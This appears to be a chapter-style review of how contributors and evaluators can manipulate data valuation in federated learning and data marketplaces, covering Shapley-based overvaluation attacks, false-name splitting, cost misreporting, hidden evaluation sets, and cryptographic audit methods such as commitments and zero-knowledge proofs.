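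### Inflating a contribution to joint training

In each round of federated learning, participants train the current joint model on their own records and send the resulting change, called an *update*, to a server, which averages the updates. The server can value each participant by how much their updates improve the model, averaged over groups of other participants as in the Shapley value and summed over rounds.

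*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a single participant. The participant sees only its own data and the joint model it receives each round, but it knows roughly what kind of attribution the server uses and has an image generator trained on similar pictures. It adds a few synthetic examples of the classes missing from its own data, chosen so that its update points in the direction the joint model has recently been moving.

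Gao and colleagues simulated ten participants and had the one with the lowest value carry out the attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 model, that participant's share of the total value rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, and its rank rose from tenth to second. Across nine combinations of data and model, it moved from last place to between second and seventh. It reached the upper half of the ranking in only three of the nine, although they write that the attack lifts the participant there.

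Changes in the joint model's accuracy ranged from −4.4 to +7.1 percentage points, although they also say that the attack preserves accuracy. Where accuracy rose, the attacker may have deserved some of the credit, because the earlier definition counts an edit as strategic only if it adds no information about the parameters. A generator trained on similar pictures contains information that the participant's own records lack, and supplying examples of missing classes can be a real contribution.

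It is also unclear how little the attacker needs to know. In the threat model, the attacker can't see other participants' updates, but the algorithm as described uses the median honest update as a reference.

The Shadow and Outlier Attacks were less effective in this setting, raising the lowest-ranked participant to sixth and eighth place, compared with fourth for the new attack. A standard defence, which discards updates that differ from the rest, almost never caught the attacker and did worse than picking a participant at random, because the attacker designs its update to look typical.

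### Changing the data during the valuation

An evaluator that holds all the records can itself train the models needed to compute Shapley values. In federated learning, it has to ask participants to retrain on part of their data, and it can't check which records they use.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*, show how a participant can profit from this. Suppose hospital A holds two blocks of data, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and hospital B holds one block, $b$. Any one block alone gives a model with a score of 6, any two give 10 and all three give 12. Each block has a Shapley value of 4, so A should receive 8 and B should receive 4. Written in terms of the scores, A's total is

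$$\tfrac23 v(a_1,a_2,b) + \tfrac13 v(a_1,a_2) + \tfrac16 v(a_1) + \tfrac16 v(a_2) - \tfrac16 v(a_1,b) - \tfrac16 v(a_2,b) - \tfrac13 v(b)$$

Hospital A gains if models with a positive coefficient score higher and models with a negative coefficient score lower. When the server requests a model trained on $a_1$ alone, A can secretly use both blocks and raise the score from 6 to 10. When the server requests a model trained on $a_1$ together with B, A can corrupt its records, lowering the score from 10 to, say, 6. If A does the same with $a_2$, its value rises from 8 to 10.67 and B's falls from 4 to 1.33. The joint model is unaffected because the hospitals finished training it before the valuation began.

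This attack requires no knowledge of the evaluation set. The hospital only has to expect that more data will usually improve a model and corrupted data will usually harm it. A coefficient is positive if A's share of the blocks in the subset is larger than its share of all the blocks, so counting blocks is enough to find the sign. The server could hide which of B's blocks are in the subset, but A would still know which of its own blocks it had to use and could work out the likely sign.

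Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks with tabular, image and text data, using three federated learning methods and three participants. The table shows the average changes.

| Valuation rule | Attacker's value | Other participants' total value |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +77% | −90% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% |
| Beta(16,1) | +85% | −35% |
| Banzhaf value | +51% | −71% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% |

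These are symmetric percentage changes, normally defined as the difference divided by the average of the old and new values. By that definition, a value that rises by 77% has more than doubled. The attack also made the valuations less useful for choosing which data to keep. When the server kept only blocks with an above-average Shapley value, the resulting model performed 8.3% worse on average than it would have with unmanipulated valuations.

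### Truth-Shapley and its conditions

The last row of the table is a rule that Zheng and colleagues designed to resist the attack. *Truth-Shapley* first computes a Shapley value for each participant, using only models trained on participants' complete datasets. In the example, hospital A's value is

$$\tfrac12 v(a_1,a_2) + \tfrac12\big[v(a_1,a_2,b) - v(b)\big] = \tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(12-6) = 8$$

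A second Shapley calculation divides the 8 between A's two blocks. Models trained on only one of A's blocks affect only this step, so corrupting them can shift value between the blocks but can't change A's total. The model trained on both blocks has a positive coefficient, so A has a reason to train that model as well as it can.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, among rules that are linear in the scores and share out exactly the score of the full pool, this is essentially the only way to resist the attack. Such a rule makes honest retraining optimal only if participants' values depend solely on models trained on complete datasets, with no negative coefficient on a group that includes the participant. The zeros in the table therefore follow from the design of the test, in which the simulated attacker changes its data only when a coefficient gives it a reason to, and no coefficient under Truth-Shapley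 does so.

The proof assumes each participant believes that no other data it could use would give the joint model a higher expected score than its own complete dataset. Zheng and colleagues argue that a participant who knew of better data would already have used it to train the joint model. This assumption fails for a participant who also wants to sabotage the joint model.

In Truth-Shapley, "truthful" has a narrower meaning than in the rest of the literature on truthful valuation. The method gives a participant a reason to retrain on the same data it used for the joint model, but those data may have been false from the start. If the score is accuracy, a hospital can match its records to the mix of patients it expects in the evaluation set, then use those records for both the joint model and retraining.

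The PMI score would help with this, because at its honest equilibrium the true dataset maximises every group's expected score, as Truth-Shapley requires. The participants would then have to train a Bayesian model without pooling their records, and neither paper tested that combination.

### One contributor with several names

A contributor can also change the number of accounts it uses without changing its data. Suppose only hospitals A and C from the first example take part, with scores of 12 and 9 separately and 18 together. Hospital A then registers a second account and uses it to submit the same records again. The table shows hospital A's total payment.

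| Rule | One account | Two accounts with the same records |
|---|---|---|
| Own data alone | 12 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 10.5 | 11 |
| Banzhaf value | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 9 | 0 |

The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which accounts could join the pool. With two accounts, hospital A is more likely to have one join before C, in which case its data add 12 rather than 9. More copies would bring its payment closer to 12 but never above it.

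A provider can gain even more by splitting its dataset than by copying it. The main example in Burnat and Davidson (2026), *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, has two providers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the first provider splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs both halves, all three accounts are equally essential. Each receives 1/3, so the first provider collects 2/3.

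Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no payment rule can both pay every account exactly its Shapley value and stop owners from gaining by splitting. The first requirement already fixes every payment, so the proof doesn't apply to rules that pay something other than the Shapley value. In the same example, the first provider's total Banzhaf value stays at 1/2 if it splits into two accounts and falls to 3/8 if it splits into three. But Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the amount the evaluator wants to distribute. If the evaluator rescales them to match that amount and the first provider has two of the three accounts, each account gets 1/3 and the provider gains from splitting again.

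A registration fee limits the problem, because each new account earns less than the last. If the two providers share 1,000 dollars, a second account earns the first provider an extra 167 dollars, a third 83 and a fourth 50. With a fee of 60 dollars per extra account, the provider would stop at three accounts.

A hidden evaluation set and a truthful score don't prevent a contributor from splitting its data across accounts. Suppose one contributor in the Gaussian example has two observations, another has one, and the evaluator scores their data on one hidden point. Averaged over possible observations, the first contributor's Shapley value is 0.147 nats if it uses one account and totals 0.157 nats if it sends each observation from a separate account. Every record is genuine, so the proofs don't rule this out.

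Copying is less attractive under the PMI score. The contributor who holds the single value 1 and has one honest peer expects 0.060 nats if it submits the value from one account, but 0.055 if it submits from two. False confidence in the groups that contain both accounts lowers its expected score by more than the second account adds.

### Paying for clusters of records

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, calls splitting a dataset between accounts a "shell company attack". It proposes computing a Shapley value for each record and paying each owner the sum of its records' values. An owner's total payment then stays the same however it divides its records between accounts. In the example with two essential halves, if each half counts as one record, the first provider gets 2/3 whether it uses one account or two.

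This remedy doesn't stop an owner from adding copies. It also conflicts with Truth-Shapley. Valuing single records requires models trained on parts of a participant's data, and those models make the overvaluation attack possible. Truth-Shapley avoids them by treating each account as a unit, which makes splitting data across accounts profitable. In federated learning, an evaluator who uses either rule needs another way to prevent the manipulation that rule leaves open.

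Burnat and Davidson's *quotient semivalues* deal with copies. The evaluator groups records that appear identical or nearly identical into clusters, keeps one representative of each cluster, and computes a semivalue for each cluster. It then divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that submitted its records. If the evaluator recognises hospital A's second submission as a copy, hospital A again receives 10.5.

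The method removes all gain from false names if two conditions hold. First, the manipulation must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged. Second, an owner's total share of each cluster must not depend on how many accounts it uses. Dividing a cluster's payment equally between accounts violates the second condition when two owners hold the same record, because either can raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by opening a second account.

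Burnat and Davidson tested the method on a benchmark they built, DataMarket-Gym. Eight providers held 60 records each, and one of them cheated. The table shows the cheating provider's total payment as a multiple of what it would have received by being honest, averaged over 50 runs.

| Manipulation | Shapley value by account | Banzhaf value by account | Clusters of similar records | Clusters based on true owners |
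|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies in several accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last two columns use the Shapley value of each cluster. Clustering similar records removed the gain from copying but had no effect on splitting, because the parts of a dataset don't have to be similar to each other. The evaluator has to find out who owns the accounts to catch a split. The business registration numbers that Sim and colleagues suggest would help with hospitals, but less with anonymous online sellers.

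The evaluator must also decide how similar two records have to be before it treats them as copies. A strict threshold misses altered copies, while a loose one merges records from unrelated providers, which can be worse than not clustering at all. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, a provider who split its data gained a factor of 1.84, compared with 1.60 without clustering.

The right threshold varies between kinds of data. For news articles, thresholds of 0.90 and below removed the gain from altered copies, while 0.95 and above left it at 1.78. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the threshold had to be at least 0.90. Burnat and Davidson developed a way to predict a workable range and tried it on a new set of photographs, where it predicted that thresholds above 0.78 would work. In the test, the cheat gained a factor of 1.70 at 0.75 and nothing at 0.80 or above.

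### Lies about costs

Contributors may also lie about the cost of collecting and sharing their data. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (2025), by Fan and colleagues, shows that leave-one-out and Shapley payments do not give data owners a reason to report these costs honestly.

Suppose two hospitals have equally useful data, and a buyer needs data from only one. Sharing would cost the first hospital $3,000 and the second $5,000. If the buyer chooses the hospital that declares the lower cost and pays it $6,000, the value of the data, the second hospital can win by declaring $2,000. It makes a profit of $1,000, although the first hospital could have supplied equally useful data at a lower cost. If the buyer instead pays the winner its declared cost, the first hospital will declare just under $5,000.

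The paper recommends payment rules from auction theory. Under the *Myerson payment*, the buyer pays the winner the highest cost it could have declared and still won, which is 5,000 dollars here. The first hospital can't raise this amount by exaggerating, and the second would lose money by understating its cost. The paper also shows that this rule costs the buyer the least of all payment rules that make honesty about costs optimal. It doesn't stop sellers from submitting dishonest data, so a buyer worried about both kinds of lie also needs a truthful way to measure what the data are worth.

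## What secrecy costs and who checks the evaluator

Hiding the evaluation set also withholds information that honest contributors need to decide which data to collect. Suppose a hospital can take ten new measurements from children or adults. The two groups have separate unknown means, each with the prior and noise of the Gaussian example. If the hospital knows that the buyer treats only children, it measures ten children, and the variance of the buyer's estimate of the children's mean is 1/11, or about 0.09. If it doesn't know, it might measure five of each, and the variance is 1/6, or about 0.17.

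The evaluator can avoid most of this loss by announcing that the evaluation patients are children and hiding only their records. The announcement is safe if the evaluator uses the PMI score, but not if it pays for accuracy.

### Announcing what the test covers

Economists have studied the same choice in school exams. An exam can cover only some of the topics students should learn. Students study only the tested topics if teachers announce them, but if teachers keep them secret, students have less reason to study any one topic because it may not come up. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) shows that the better policy depends on how hard it is to learn. Lazear compares students to drivers. When there are few police, drivers who don't know where the patrols are may speed everywhere, but they slow down where they know police are waiting.

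Suppose there are ten groups of patients and the evaluator can test on only two. It pays a hospital 100 dollars for each tested group that the hospital's data cover. If the evaluator hides which two groups it will test, covering a group earns 20 dollars on average. A hospital that spends 15 dollars to cover a group will cover all ten, while one that spends 30 dollars will cover none. If the evaluator announces the two groups, both hospitals will cover those two and ignore the other eight.

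Secrecy therefore works well with the first hospital and fails completely with the second. An evaluator with more money could raise the payment above 150 dollars per tested group, and the second hospital would then cover all ten groups without knowing which ones are tested.

### Hiding how much each task counts

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't predict the questions. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines a related idea, in which an employer can measure every task but hides how much each one will count. A worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which and wants similar effort on both.

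For a hospital, the tasks might be recruiting patients and checking diagnoses. Suppose the hospital spends $\tfrac12(e_1 + 1.2\,e_2)^2$ dollars to do $e_1$ units of the easier task and $e_2$ units of the harder one. If the evaluator pays 11 dollars per unit of either task, the hospital does 11 units of the easier task and none of the harder one.

Now suppose a coin toss decides which task pays 22 dollars per unit and which pays nothing, and the hospital learns the result only after finishing its work. The average rate is still 11 dollars, but a hospital that does only one task may earn nothing. The table, calculated with the formulas of Ederer and colleagues, shows what the hospital does instead. The first column measures risk aversion as the amount the hospital would pay to avoid a fair bet of 10 dollars.

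| Payment to avoid the bet | Work on the easier task | Work on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 0 |
| 5 cents | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 cents | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| 50 cents | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Random weights expose the worker to extra risk, for which the employer has to compensate them. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or if the worker finds both equally easy. It is also better if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks under random weights, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. Random weights can be better when the worker only slightly prefers one task. The comparison covers only payments that are linear in measured performance. A more complicated published formula could work better than random weights, but workers might struggle to understand it.

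Random weights have no effect on a worker who cares only about average pay, and the truthfulness proofs for data valuation assume that contributors are like this. A large hospital network that hardly notices one bad payment would ignore the random weights, but it would still expect to earn less by lying under the PMI score.

### Hidden rules and hidden data

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) studies a bank that keeps its lending rule secret. The bank expects applicants to change their features, for example by opening another credit card, so it sets a stricter rule. Applicants try to infer the rule from the outcomes of people they know. The *price of opacity* is the bank's error rate with a secret rule minus its error rate with a published one.

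Suppose applicants' natural scores follow $N(0,1)$ and the bank wants to approve everyone at or above 0. Applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 2 points, so the bank requires a score of 2. If it publishes this threshold, everyone at or above 0 reaches it and nobody else does.

If applicants think the threshold is 1.9, the bank rejects everyone with a natural score between 0 and 2. Those below 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9, and the others change nothing because they think they already qualify. This small mistake leads the bank to wrongly reject 48% of all applicants. If they think the threshold is 2.1, the bank wrongly rejects only 4%.

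In a simulation of this situation, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few outcomes. The increase remained near 30 points after they had seen 100 or more. On 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, the increase fell from about 9 points to about 4 as the number of outcomes each applicant had seen rose to 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the platform suffered most, because they had the least to learn from. Ghalme and colleagues also found examples where secrecy lowered the error rate.

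These losses arise because the bank's threshold assumes that even good applicants will raise their scores, so applicants need to know by how much. Under a truthful valuation rule, contributors don't need such knowledge, because an honest contributor submits its true dataset whatever the evaluation set contains. The price of opacity is therefore a reason to publish the valuation rule, but only a weak argument against hiding the evaluation records.

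*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that an evaluator can sometimes do best by revealing part of its rule. Partial information may help qualified applicants pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same. In one of the paper's examples, a technology firm tells job candidates which topics an interview will cover. An evaluator that describes its patient population but keeps the records secret does much the same.

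### Relying less on data that contributors can manipulate

An evaluator can also reduce gaming without hiding anything. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommend committing in advance to give manipulable data less weight than they seem to warrant.

In their model, an evaluator wants the payment to match some true quality $\eta$ but sees only a report $x$. It pays $\beta x$ plus a constant. Contributors exaggerate more when the weight $\beta$ is larger, and some are better at it than others, so the report is $x = \eta + \beta\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a contributor's gaming ability. If $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are independent with variance 1, and the evaluator chooses the best constant, the mean squared error of the payment is

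$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the loss from ignoring real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding exaggeration.

| Weight $\beta$ | Mean squared error | Weight that fits the resulting reports best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the reports don't affect payments, nobody exaggerates, and a weight of 1 looks right. But an evaluator that then uses that weight does no better than one that ignores the reports. If the evaluator keeps re-estimating the weight from new reports, it can settle at 0.68, where the weight it uses is also the one that best fits the reports it gets. Going slightly below 0.68 hardly worsens the fit and makes the reports more informative, so the best choice is 0.59. The evaluator has to commit to 0.59 in advance, because once the reports arrive, it would rather use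 0.74.

This remedy keeps working after a leak because it doesn't rely on secrecy. But it leaves some exaggeration in the data and discards some real information, while a truthful rule gives contributors no reason to exaggerate. It also depends on exaggeration being difficult. If the same weight produced ten times as much exaggeration, the best weight would be 0.16 and the error 0.77, not much better than ignoring the reports. Copying a row takes almost no effort, so Frankel and Kartik's approach suits data that are hard to fake.

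### How an evaluator can favour a contributor

An evaluator may also want to cheat, for example to pay less or to favour a client. It can often do so without breaking any rule, because a valuation depends on choices with no single right answer. In the first example, hospitals A and B hold the same records, hospital C holds different ones, and the full pool scores 18. The table shows the hospitals' Shapley values after changes that affect neither the final model nor its score.

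| How the evaluator scores groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5.50 | 5.50 | 7.00 |
| A single hospital counts as too little data and scores 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| Squared scores, rescaled so the full pool still scores 18 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 8.17 |
| Both changes | 4.33 | 4.33 | 9.33 |
| Square roots of scores, rescaled the same way | 5.78 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

An evaluator could defend any of these choices, since many models don't work on very small datasets and squaring the scores doesn't change how the models rank. Depending on which one is used, Hospital C's payment could be anywhere from 6.44 to 9.33.

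Diehl and Wilson measured how large such shifts are on five real datasets in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. They made one of three changes at a time:

- They gave groups below some size the score of an untrained model, with the cutoff anywhere up to 10% of the dataset.
- For regression, they switched between the mean squared error and its square root.
- For classification, they varied the penalty for a false positive from 1 to 1.5 times the reward for a true positive.

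On a credit dataset, the choice of cutoff could change the median record's Shapley payment by about five times the average payment, and some records' payments by up to 15 times the average. Across all the datasets, between 2% and 5% of records could be kept or removed by a filter that drops the lowest-valued 10%, depending on the evaluator's choice. Banzhaf values are less sensitive to the cutoff, but their rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings under the other two changes.

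Searching for the most favourable choice takes little extra work. The evaluator can train models on many groups once, save the results and recombine them under each cutoff or penalty. Publishing the rule before anyone submits data makes this harder, but an evaluator that already knows roughly what data its client holds can search first and publish afterwards.

### Choosing the evaluation records

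The evaluator can also influence payments by choosing the evaluation set. When the score is an average over evaluation records, each contributor's Shapley value is also an average over those records. Suppose a children's hospital has a Shapley value of 12 on a typical child and 2 on a typical adult. Its overall value is 7 if half of the evaluation patients are children and 9 if 70% are.

Even small errors in the evaluation records can shift data values in a consistent direction. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of evaluation records without changing their labels or the training data. They computed Shapley values for a classifier that uses the five nearest training records. On synthetic data and a set of credit card records, the noise lowered the average value, pulled values closer together and left fewer training records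 with a positive value.

The effect of noise also depended on where the evaluation records lay. Noise mostly pushed the training records' values towards zero when the evaluation records were near the boundary between two classes, and mostly reduced the number of positive values when they were away from it. In a test with two evaluation records, both far from the boundary, about 700 training records lost their positive value, compared with about 300 and 500 in tests with one or two boundary records.

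Shen and colleagues propose rescaling the values separately for boundary and other evaluation records, which brought the values much closer to the original ones on six real datasets. The correction uses the spread of the original values and the share that were positive. An evaluator needs the clean evaluation set to calculate these, and could use that set directly instead.

### Why contributors can't detect bias

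A contributor sees only its own payment. A low payment might mean that its data were poor, that the draw was unlucky, or that the evaluator picked a set that made the data look poor. In the Gaussian example, an honest contributor expects 0.081 nats for one evaluation point, with a standard deviation of 0.35. If the evaluator secretly cut every payment by 0.04 nats, about half the expected amount, the contributor would need roughly 300 payments to notice.

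The evaluator can skew payments much more by choosing the evaluation point. Suppose it draws 20 points from the right distribution and keeps the one that pays a favoured contributor the most. There is a 97% chance that this payment is at least 0.37 nats, over four times the expected payment. The point would not look suspicious even if the evaluator published it afterwards.

Simple theft is just as hard to spot. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug company that pays a group of hospitals 1 million dollars for patient data through a marketplace. The marketplace operator quietly moves 5% of the money from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital can't recalculate its share without the other hospitals' records, and privacy rules keep it from seeing them.

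### Third parties, commitments and disclosure

The simplest response is to have a third party hold the evaluation set and compute the scores. This works if the third party has no stake in the result and contributors trust it, but contributors still can't check the scores themselves. A marketplace operator that earns fees from some participants isn't neutral.

A *cryptographic commitment* gives contributors some evidence that the evaluator didn't change the evaluation set after seeing their data. Before anyone submits data, the evaluator runs the set and a long random string through a hash function and publishes the short output. Contributors can't learn anything useful about the set from this output, and the evaluator can't later find a different set that matches it. Without the random string, a contributor who knew the features of ten evaluation patients could try all 1,024 combinations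 of yes-or-no diagnoses until one matched.

A commitment shows that the evaluator chose the set before it saw the submissions and didn't change it afterwards, but not that the set is representative or was kept from a favoured contributor. An evaluator that can guess what contributors will submit can still draw 20 sets and commit to the one it prefers. To prevent this, it could commit to a large pool of records and use a public lottery, held after the submissions, to choose which ones count. The pool itself could still be unrepresentative or leaked to a favoured contributor.

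The evaluator can also disclose the set after paying everyone. Contributors can then check it against the commitment and compare it with what they know about the population. A contributor paid its own PMI score can recalculate the payment exactly, but one paid by Shapley value would also need the other contributors' data. Once disclosed, the set can't be used again as a secret, and disclosing medical records may be illegal. Because disclosure comes after payment, contributors also need some way to claim money back.

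### Proving a score without showing the data

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly on data they keep secret. In ZK-Value, the hospitals and the buyer each publish a commitment to their data and send the data to the operator. The operator computes a Shapley value for every training record and publishes a proof that the values follow from the committed data and the agreed formula. Each hospital learns only its own values. A regulator can check the proof without seeing any records, so the operator could no longer move 5% of the payout by changing scores.

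Proofs for large calculations are slow to produce, so Wang and colleagues designed a formula that needs less computation. Nearest-neighbour Shapley values normally require the distance between every training record and every evaluation record. ZK-Value sorts records into buckets by checking which side of several random planes each record lies on. Two records whose directions differ by an angle $\theta$ fall on the same side of a random plane with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. With four planes, records 30 degrees apart share a bucket 48% of the time, and records 90 degrees apart only 6%. The operator then only has to prove the counts in each bucket.

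On 12 datasets, these valuations scored within 0.033 of exact nearest-neighbour Shapley values, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Producing a proof took seconds to minutes, which was 12.6 to 68.1 times faster than comparable systems. Checking a proof took less than 4.6 seconds.

ZK-Value's proof certifies that the values follow from the formula, so if the formula rewards copied or invented records, the proof will certify the inflated values. The operator also sees everyone's data. If it receives the buyer's evaluation set before a favoured hospital has committed to its own data, it can pass the set to that hospital, and the proof will still be valid. A rival system, ZK-DV, requires buyers to show their evaluation data to sellers, so it loses the protection of a hidden set.

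*Secure multi-party computation* keeps the operator from seeing the data. Each party splits its numbers into random-looking pieces, for example 7 into 52 and −45, and the parties calculate with the pieces without recombining them. *SecDVA* (2026) applies this to a buyer with a model and test data and a seller with a dataset. The buyer wants to know how much the dataset would improve the model before paying for it. A buyer who saw the seller's records could take them without paying, and a seller who saw the test data could tailor its records to the test. Intermediate results can also leak enough for the buyer to reconstruct part of the seller's data, or for the seller to inflate the reported value.

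Wang and colleagues point out that secure computation doesn't by itself produce a proof that outsiders can check, so a regulator might still want one. Neither secure computation nor such a proof checks whether the inputs are honest. A seller can enter invented records, and a buyer who pays according to the score can enter a test set that makes the seller's data look useless.

A proof could show, for example, that between 45% and 55% of the patients in a committed evaluation set are children, without revealing any records. It can't show that the patients exist, that their diagnoses are right or that the buyer's future patients will resemble them. Contributors need an auditor to check those things by examining how the evaluator collected the data.
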